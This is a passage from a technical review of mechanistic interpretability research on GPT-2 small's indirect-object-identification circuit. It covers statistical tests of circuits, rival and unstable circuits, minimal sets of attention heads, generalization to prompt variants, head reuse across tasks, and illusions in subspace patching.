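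The audit also searched the model's activations for features that were more active on failed prompts. An automatic labelling system had linked the strongest one to cryptographic keys. Removing it did not help, and accuracy on the prompts about keys went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature tracked the word "keys", and there is no evidence that it caused the failures. In the other four samples, a different feature was strongest. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' traces are based on interventions that changed the circuit's answer.

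## Minimality and uniqueness: smaller circuits, rival circuits and other seeds

The IOI circuit leaves out heads that matter when GPT-2 small makes a mistake. It may also include unnecessary connections, and a different circuit might pass the same tests. Wang and colleagues used a lenient cutoff when they checked whether every head was needed, and they did not measure how much change a useless head would cause.

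In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) supplied baselines of this kind and tested six circuits against them. None of the IOI circuit's discoverers took part, but one of the testers, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had co-written the ACDC paper, the source of the study's induction circuit.

### Three strict tests

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit matches the model. On each prompt, the researchers compare the circuit's score $s(C)$ with the model's score $s(M)$, which for IOI is the logit difference. If the circuit is a good stand-in, each should come out ahead about half the time. The circuit passes unless the data clearly contradict

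$$\left|\Pr[s(C) > s(M)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1.$$

This test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that does slightly worse than the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass.

The independence test checks whether the rest of the model contains information about the task. The researchers knock out the circuit and check whether the remaining model's score still varies with the full model's score from prompt to prompt. If it does, the circuit does not contain everything relevant to the task.

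The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The effect of an edge $e$ is the average change in the score when the researchers remove it:

$$\delta(e) = \mathbb{E}\,\lvert s(C) - s(C \setminus e)\rvert$$

To estimate the effect of removing a useless edge, they add a random path from input to output to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI. Removing any edge in the original circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of these random removals, and the circuit fails the test if even one edge clearly falls short.

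Each percentage in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit scored higher than the model. A $p$ below 0.05 means that the rest of the model still carries task information.

| Circuit | Matches the model | Rest of the model is uninformative | Every edge is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
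| Induction | fail (3%) | pass ($p$ = 0.67) | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail ($p$ = 0.01) | unclear |
| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail ($p$ < 0.001) | fail |
| IOI | fail (24%) | fail ($p$ = 0.01) | fail |

The first two circuits come from models compiled with Tracr, so their mechanisms are known. They show that a correct circuit can pass. The induction circuit did best of the others, but it comes from a two-layer model with no MLP layers. The docstring entry is unclear because Shi and colleagues list that circuit as minimal in their main results, but in their appendix fewer than half of its edges are clearly above the random ones.

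The IOI circuit failed all three tests, though it came closest to matching its model. Its failure on independence shows that some information remains outside the circuit, but the amount may be small. The measure of dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimal places as for the induction circuit, which passed. A pass is also weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a problem.

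### Better than chance, but larger than necessary

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a much easier standard. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the whole model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges by Conmy and colleagues' count, and a random circuit with 90% of the model's edges would miss about 100 of them if its edges were drawn evenly. The comparison still shows that the IOI circuit's edges are far more important than average ones. Knocking out the IOI circuit also did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size.

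However, damage turned out to be an unreliable measure. For the IOI and greater-than tasks, replacing every activation in the model with one from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation.

The researchers tested how much smaller the circuits could be by removing edges one at a time, least important first. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's (roughly 200 edges) with little loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily as more edges were removed, which Shi and colleagues link to complications such as the negative name movers.

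This result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' claim that every head is needed. They could test a backup head after removing the name movers, whereas Shi and colleagues removed edges from an intact circuit. An edge can therefore be unnecessary for ordinary performance and still help explain what the model does after other parts are removed.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Removing unnecessary edges leads to a single explanation only if just one exists. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this holds in networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

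They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each of these 85 circuits by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations.

One neuron can fit the description of two different logic gates. Suppose, using invented figures, that its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when only one is 1, and 1.1 when both are 1. A researcher who counts any activation above 0.3 as "on" will call it an OR gate, while one who sets the cutoff at 0.9 will call it an AND gate. Both descriptions fit the neuron's behaviour, but they lead to different accounts of what the next layer does.

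The team also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, they replaced the activations of the chosen neurons with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, with matches in a total of 159 different places in the network.

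Miller and colleagues had already shown that changing the ablation can change which circuit is correct. This problem is more serious because all of these explanations pass the same test. But the 85 circuits are probably not all distinct rivals. The team did not require them to be minimal, so some may be copies of others with a harmless extra connection. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they had to meet a minimality condition.

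As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Both results matter for language models, which have far more components than these networks but also perform far more tasks. The problem is not limited to logic gates, since the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers were only three neurons wide, and nobody can run a complete search on a language model.

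Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter tests, including a requirement to justify whatever an explanation leaves out. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. That standard may be enough for changing a model's behaviour, but it is not enough to support a claim that GPT-2 small uses a particular algorithm.

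### How much automatically found circuits vary

Three of the same authors then measured how stable circuits are in real language models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, which estimate the effect of patching each edge from gradients instead of actually patching it. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

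$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits with 20 edges each that share 16 score 16/24, or 0.67, because they have 24 distinct edges between them. Pairs of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small also averaged 0.67 when the team drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from the same set of prompts. The average was 0.88 when the team generated new sets of prompts and 0.89 when it paraphrased the prompts.

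Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When the team patched every edge individually, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across IOI prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts is accurate to within about 10%. Strong edges should therefore appear in nearly every circuit, while those close to the cutoff appear in some and not others.

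The search method could matter much more than the prompts. The next table compares the IOI circuits that seven searches found in GPT-2 small with a 20-edge reference circuit, the median of the group. The number of shared edges is calculated from the published sizes and Jaccard scores. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| Search | Edges | Shared with the reference | Error |
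|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients averaged between the two inputs | 20 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Same, with the median score over prompts | 20 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Same, with mean ablation | 20 | 20 | 0.12 |
| Same, with a separate mean for each position | 21 | 18 | 0.14 |
| Gradients at the two inputs only | 19 | 16 | 0.11 |
| Plain EAP | 12 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Gradients averaged between activations | 5 | 1 | 0.10 |

The circuit stayed the same when the search combined scores over prompts differently or used mean ablation instead of patching, but it changed a lot when the search estimated each edge's effect differently. The circuit found after this last change has a quarter as many edges as the reference circuit and shares only one edge with it, yet has about the same error.

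These two circuits could be real rivals, or the error measure could be too crude to separate a good circuit from a bad one. It compares only answers, which can hide a lot, as seen in the IOI task. Circuits can also score equally because they all fail. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, five searches produced IOI circuits with between 3 and 12 edges, and all five circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts.

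When Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and several settings together, they got many different IOI circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the rest. They recommend repeating a search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes. Their results apply to fast automatic searches and do not directly test the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

### Three heads in GPT-2, two in its retrained copies

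Exact patching avoids the errors of these estimates. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), none of whom worked on the original circuit, used it in *Same behavior, different mechanism* to find the smallest set of heads that carries the answer.

They start with two prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. In one, Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, so the answer is "Mary". In the other, Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John". They run the model on the first prompt but replace the outputs of a set of heads $S$, at the final "to" only, with their outputs from the second. The patch succeeds if the model now prefers "John". If $\mu_S$ is the success rate over many pairs of prompts, the size of the smallest set that succeeds more often than a threshold $\tau$ is

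$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}.$$

He and colleagues picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 combinations of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them, in case the preselection had excluded a smaller set. They ran these tests on OpenAI's GPT-2 small and on five models with the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained from different random seeds.

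| Model | Task accuracy | Smallest set at $\tau = 0.9$ | Success rate | Heads needed at $\tau = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 2 |

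At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the other models needs two. The difference is real, since GPT-2's best pair succeeds only 46.6% of the time, but it may not be due to the random seed, because the Stanford models also scale their attention scores differently from OpenAI's. The five Stanford models share one training recipe, so comparing them with each other is a better test of the seed's effect. They all need two heads at 0.9 but differ at 0.95.

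The exact number of heads depends heavily on the threshold. Three of the six sets barely pass the 0.9 threshold, and raising it to 0.91 would add a head to each. The count can also change within a single training run. At a threshold of 0.95, the count for the model with seed 21 went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, while the success rate of its best pair stayed between 93.7% and 96.3%.

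Unlike the XOR network, each of these models had only one smallest set of heads among the combinations tested, partly because the test is narrower. It identifies which heads carry the answer at one position but does not assign an algorithm to them.

### Why three heads do not replace twenty-six

The smallest set for GPT-2 has three heads, all of which are among the published circuit's four S-inhibition heads. These steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The patch used by He and colleagues swaps in the signal from the other prompt, so the name movers copy the other name. Wang and colleagues had already reversed the model's preference with a similar patch on all four heads, so the new result supports the role they gave these heads.

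Patching the three heads can change the model's answer, but they can't produce the answer on their own. The rest of the model runs normally during the patch, so earlier heads have already detected the repeated name in both prompts, and later heads, the name movers, can still copy the answer. A faithfulness test of the three heads would ablate all the others. The three would then receive no information about which name was repeated, and no name movers would act on their output.

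The claims that He and colleagues make about larger models are similarly limited. They studied seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks each: IOI, naming a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions. After a preliminary search, they wrote down claims such as "some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time". They then tested each claim on new prompts until the evidence was strong enough, using a rule that accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time.

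The researchers certified 220 of 223 claims. The other three all concerned the smallest model at a threshold of 0.98, where the best sets succeeded about 98.1% of the time, too close to the threshold to settle within the limit of 200,000 tests. This high success rate is unsurprising because the researchers registered only claims that had held up in a pilot study. Many of the claims also overlap, with up to 14 for each combination of model and task. The result shows that researchers can establish claims like these with a known risk of error, but it doesn't measure how many published circuits are correct.

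Such a guarantee is still useful. In the GPT-2 models, He and colleagues also tried the usual method, which compares the success rate on a fixed batch of prompts with the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

Proving that no smaller set would work takes much more computation, because it means ruling out every smaller set. The team established the exact minimum number of heads in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capitals, the minimum is two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters but three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions, although all three models are almost perfect at the task.

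### Do rival circuits share a core?

Circuits that look different may still share their most important parts. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Jaccard index treats all edges as equally important, and that a weighted measure might reveal a stable "functional core". Their own results give this some support, except for the five-edge circuit. Plain EAP found a smaller IOI circuit than the reference, but 9 of its 12 edges were also in the reference.

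Researchers could test for a core by running only the edges that appear in nearly every resampled circuit. If this core does almost as well as the full circuits, and the circuits do badly without it, the differences between the circuits are mostly unimportant. If the five-edge circuit still works after losing the one edge it shares with the reference circuit, it is a real rival. Both tests would need a stricter measure than the share of matching answers.

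Overlap between circuits does not show which algorithm they carry out, since a single circuit in the XOR network had hundreds of interpretations. Models from different seeds are also hard to compare, because head numbers do not correspond across models. In all five Stanford models, the smallest set of heads consists of one in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. This suggests a shared mechanism, but heads in the same layer can do different jobs. Researchers could repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment on the layer-8 heads, changing the position of the repeated name separately from the name itself. If the heads in all five models respond mainly to position, as GPT-2's S-inhibition heads do, the models probably share that part of the mechanism. If some respond mainly to the name, the models solve the task in different ways despite their similar accuracy.

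## Whether the circuit holds on other prompts

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit using 15 sentence templates, and many later researchers kept to them, including Zhang and colleagues in 2026. All 15 follow the same plan. Two people appear in the opening clause, one of them does something in the next, and the other's name is missing at the end. On such prompts, at least three rules always give the right answer:

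- Output the name that appears only once.
- Output the name other than the most recent one.
- Output the name other than the subject of the last clause.

The published algorithm outputs the name that appears only once, but a model following either of the other rules would give the same answers. The circuit might therefore describe how GPT-2 small handles these templates rather than how it identifies indirect objects in general.

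Mean ablation makes this more likely, because averages over the same templates still include what the prompts share, such as the positions of the names. After the circuit failed on some ordinary IOI prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expected it to do even worse on unfamiliar ones.

### When both names appear twice

If both names appear twice, crossing out every repeated name leaves nothing to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts like this. None of them had worked on the original paper. They wrote two variants of each template, shown here for the prompt in which John gives Mary a drink:

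- **DoubleIO** inserts a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so each name appears twice.
- **TripleIO** inserts a second remark as well, such as "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice.

The answer is still "Mary". On TripleIO, a rule that rejected the most frequent name would wrongly choose "John". The table gives the average logit difference between the right and wrong names over 200 prompts of each type.

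| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit found for the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model does worse on the new prompts but still tends to favor the right name. Nainani and colleagues report that it does so about 89% of the time on DoubleIO, but they calculated this figure by converting the average logit difference into a probability, not by counting correct answers. On similar prompts, Wang and colleagues had found that the model chose correctly about 77% of the time, and a later group measured 68%.

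The published circuit still works on prompts for which the algorithm it supposedly implements gives no answer. Nainani and colleagues describe its accuracy as near-perfect, and on TripleIO its logit difference is 2.6 times the model's.

This happens because of how researchers isolate the circuit. The circuit includes the repetition-detecting heads only at the second "John", so a researcher testing it ablates those heads at every other position, including the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal only about "John" and always steer the name movers towards "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the subject's second appearance.

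They traced the effect through individual heads. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction. The other three S-inhibition heads attend more to the second "John" even in the full model, which probably helps the model answer most of these prompts correctly.

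To build the circuit for a prompt, a researcher has to know which name is the subject, and that reveals the answer. The circuit then checks for a repetition at the chosen position, but it never has to find the repeated name. This weakens the claim that the circuit implements the published algorithm. The problem makes no difference on the original prompts, where only one name appears twice, so researchers could not have detected it from the circuit's high faithfulness score there.

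The full model does not follow the algorithm strictly either. Its preference for "Mary" weakens with each extra mention, so repetition counts against a name without ruling it out. More accurately, the model receives signals against both names, and the one against "John" is usually stronger. These prompts cannot show why, since "John" is both the most recent name and the subject of the last clause. A prompt ending in "John, who had missed Mary, gave a drink to" would separate the two explanations.

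### The same heads with more connections

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. They started from the published circuit and restored connections that the original test had ablated. For DoubleIO, they restored the connections that carry information from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which brought the circuit's logit difference down to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. For TripleIO, they also restored the connections from the third "Mary" and reached 79%.

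Both new circuits use all 26 of the original heads. By the paper's count, the original circuit has 110 edges, the DoubleIO circuit 120 and the TripleIO circuit 130, so the original edges make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. This count is much coarser than that of Conmy and colleagues, who listed 1,041 connections.

These percentages are partly a product of the method, because a search that starts with the old circuit and only adds edges will always keep the whole circuit. Path patching, which the researchers repeated on the new prompts, gives better evidence. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new name mover emerged. The heads therefore play the same roles on these prompts, even though the circuit's own high scores are an artefact.

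How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when "Mary" comes first in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 determines the choice, because it attends mostly to whichever name comes first. But according to the published roles, more attention to "Mary" from this head should strengthen the signal that "Mary" is a repeat, which should make the model do worse. They leave a fuller study of this step to later work.

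### Circuits found on one variant and tested on another

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), who also had no part in the original work, ran a broader comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote several variants of the IOI task, searched for a separate circuit on each, and tested every circuit on the other variants. Each circuit contains 5% of the model's edges, about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. Unlike the published circuit, these circuits do not specify token positions, so S2 hacking should not affect them.

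The next table shows some of the results for GPT-2 small. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated model. "Own" is the score of the circuit found on the same type of prompt as the test. The researchers used two search methods, the gradient-based EAP-IG and a much slower one that ablates each edge directly.

| Found on | Tested on | EAP-IG | Own | Direct ablation | Own |
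|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | Letters | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Letters | Ordinary names | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary names | Both names twice | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Both names twice | Ordinary names | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Indirect object first | Subject first | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Subject first | Indirect object first | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
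| Ordinary names | Three people | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Three people | Ordinary names | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Many circuits score lower on another variant than that variant's own circuit, but a low score can simply mean that the search found a poor circuit. This evidently happened quite often with EAP-IG. On five of the seven sets of GPT-2 prompts, a circuit found on another set scored higher than the set's own. For prompts that repeat both names, the best circuit came from ordinary prompts with the subject first. It scored 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the set's own circuit.

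Rai and colleagues therefore use a stricter test. If $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$, and $f(C_i, D_j)$ is its score on prompts of variant $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

The researchers count a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeds what they would expect from the random choice of test prompts. They take failure in both directions as evidence that two variants rely on different mechanisms. If the transfer fails in only one direction, one circuit may contain the other.

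Across four tasks and three models, seven of 136 pairs of variants failed in both directions, and four of those seven were IOI pairs. The change from names to letters failed in all three models, and in GPT-2 small it did badly with both search methods. The letter prompts call the two people "Person X" and "Person Y" and end with the word "Person", so the model has to supply the letter. This changes more than the names, because "Person" has already appeared three times by then, each time followed by a letter. Ordinary induction heads would respond to that pattern, so the model might plausibly use a partly different mechanism.

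In GPT-2, circuits for ordinary prompts and for prompts that repeat both names transferred in at least one direction, and with direct ablation they were interchangeable. This agrees with Nainani and colleagues' finding that the same heads handle both. Circuits found on prompts with the subject first also worked when the indirect object came first, but circuits found with the indirect object first did not work when the subject came first. A researcher who used only one order could therefore find a circuit that covers both orders or one that covers only the order they used.

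### Letting the data define the task

A circuit's high score on a set of prompts does not show that the model uses one mechanism for all of them. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing IOI prompts with prompts for a different task, continuing a repeated list of names. In GPT-2, the IOI circuit scored 0.63 on IOI and 0.24 on lists. The list circuit scored 0.60 on lists and −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than ablating everything. But a circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.63 on both. Of its edges, 39% came only from the IOI circuit, 32% only from the list circuit and 27% from both. The mixed circuit combined two mechanisms, but its scores alone gave no sign of this.

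Researchers usually search for a circuit across prompts that share a human label, such as "indirect object identification", and assume that the model processes these prompts in the same way. Rai and colleagues propose to test this assumption by grouping the prompts before searching. For each prompt, they list estimates of how much each edge matters. They compress these lists, cluster the prompts whose lists are similar, and search for a circuit within each cluster.

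When they applied the method to a GPT-2 dataset that mixed IOI and list prompts, it produced seven groups without using the task labels. Four groups contained only IOI prompts and three contained only list prompts, and the IOI prompts with two people, three people and letters ended up in separate groups. With 5% of the edges, the resulting circuits reached a faithfulness of 86%, compared with 64% for a single circuit. That comparison favors the multiple circuits, because the researchers scored each prompt with whichever circuit did best on it. Circuits from random groups also beat the single circuit by a wide margin under this rule. It is more convincing that each circuit from the proposed method worked well on its own kind of prompt and poorly on others, a pattern that the circuits from random groups did not show.

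The groups still depend on the search method and on how many groups the researcher allows. The prompts placed in different groups also differ in wording, which could change the edge estimates without changing the mechanism. Rai and colleagues describe the groups as useful hypotheses about differences in mechanism, which seems right. Researchers also have to work out what the prompts in a group have in common before they can predict whether the group's circuit applies to a new prompt.

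### Shared heads in a different task

Some of the circuit's heads also work outside IOI. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which shares no authors with the original study, compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. After one worked example, the prompt describes objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does poorly on this, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium and first looked for the IOI circuit there. They found the same main steps, but the head corresponding to GPT-2 small's negative name movers helps the model by lowering the score of the subject, which is the wrong answer, instead of the score of the right name.

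They then took the most important 2% of heads for each task. Together, the two sets contained 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. The IOI circuit overlapped far less with the circuits for two other tasks they tried in the same model. It contained only 3 of the 18 components used to choose a later year in the greater-than task, and 4 of the 16 used to name a country's capital.

IOI and Colored Objects share most of their heads, and most of these shared heads detect repetition or copy the answer. The heads that connect these two steps differ between the tasks. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads pass on the repeated word, which is the object the question is about, and the copying heads use it to find the answer.

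The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and don't help. The model always chose one of the three colours in the question and was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. When they intervened on the inhibition heads alone, it rose to 81.5%.

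As with S2 hacking, the experimenter supplied the answer, since pointing out two of the three colours as wrong leaves only the right one. The gain in accuracy therefore does not show that the model could solve the task this way unaided. The changes in later layers are better evidence, because the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the account of IOI. This suggests that the connection from inhibition heads to copying heads is reusable, even on a task where it normally does not help.

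### Why shared heads do not mean a shared algorithm

The reverse happens in larger models, where the heads differ but their function is similar. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But at least four of XL's ten IOI heads also behaved as copying heads on Colored Objects, although other heads had larger direct effects there. Overlap between lists of heads can therefore understate how much two mechanisms have in common. Similarly, comparing head numbers cannot settle whether models trained from different seeds work alike.

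Overlap can also overstate how similar two circuits are. Li and Subramani, who had found that ablating one task's circuit hurts other tasks about as much, also measured the overlap between circuits. With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits for the same task found by two different methods had an index of only 0.23. Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP layers that appear in nearly every circuit. These layers don't explain the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between IOI and Colored Objects, because they counted only attention heads, but they do show that a large overlap should be compared with a baseline.

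Li and Subramani also divided the MLP layers into individual neurons. Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, so these circuits were specific to their tasks, but they varied greatly between prompts. With EAP-IG, the components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up 89% of the circuit for any one prompt. For neurons, the figure was 4%. A list of whole components can therefore look stable across prompts while the finer computation changes.

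Attention heads can hide similar differences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced why each head attends where it does on a single prompt. They split the outputs of earlier components into separate directions, then removed the most important contributions until the head stopped attending to its target. The removed contributions are the signals the head was responding to.

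In GPT-2 small, the resulting IOI circuits fell into groups according to which name came first, and the same heads received different signals in different groups. In Pythia-160M, the groups differed by smaller changes in wording. Across several languages, the model reused many of the same components for IOI, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. So a name mover may copy the right name from every prompt while other parts of the model identify that name in different ways. An automatic labelling system could describe about 63% of the GPT-2 signals well enough to distinguish relevant text from random text, so it is still unknown what many of the others represent.

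## Interventions on directions inside a component

A single attention head or MLP layer usually carries several kinds of information at once. Researchers therefore often go beyond identifying the components of a circuit and claim that one direction in a component's activations, or a small subspace of them, carries a particular variable. The "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT are an example. In the IOI circuit, the obvious candidate is the signal from the S-inhibition heads about which of the first two names is repeated. This signal has only two values, so a single direction could hold it.

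To test such a claim, researchers patch only that direction. Let a component's activation be $h_A$ on prompt A and $h_B$ on prompt B, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

The result has A's value along $v$ and B's values in every direction at right angles to it. If $v$ encodes the variable, the model should behave as though only that variable had changed.

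Researchers rarely know $v$ in advance. Atticus Geiger and four co-workers introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find it. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until patching along $v$ produces the output that a hypothesised algorithm would give. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

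### Three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*) objected that patching a direction can have exactly the intended effect even if the model does not use that direction. None of the three had worked on DAS or on the original IOI circuit.

Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and combines them with the weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Its output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$. The first unit has weight 0 and the second is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

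The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines the first two units. Suppose we patch along $v$ from a run with input 5, where the activations are $(5, 0, 5)$, into a run with input 1, where they are $(1, 0, 1)$. The activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$.

| What is patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
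| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, each separately replaced | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along $v$ changes the output as fully as patching the third unit does. The first unit differs between the two inputs but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. They call the second unit's direction dormant, because it can affect the output but never varies with the input. Since $v$ combines the two units, patching along it uses the difference in the first to change the second, which changes the output. The patch therefore seems to reveal a variable along $v$, a result they call an interpretability illusion.

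### A direction in the wrong layer

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units, and its output matrix maps them to 768 numbers. The hidden activations can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting anything later in the model.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final token. Both locations lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. The paired prompts differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch should make the model choose the subject's name. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a template that were not in the training data.

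In the table, a fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
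| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the whole hidden layer slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores eliminated most of this effect. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the comparable test. It was also close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78), and the S-inhibition heads write to it.

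In another experiment, the researchers ran DAS on an MLP layer with random weights and added the change the patch caused in its output to the real layer's output. The direction they found had an even stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP. This suggests that the effect depends on the layer's place between the two groups of heads, not on anything the layer has learned.

They recommend checking how much of a direction's effect survives without its disconnected part, and whether the remaining part normally changes with the variable. They also compare the result with a patch of the whole component. They suggest searching the residual stream where possible, because everything earlier layers computed at a position passes through it and can't bypass the patch. They also advise finding out which components write to the direction and which read from it.

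### The reply from the inventors of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including all five inventors of DAS, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion".

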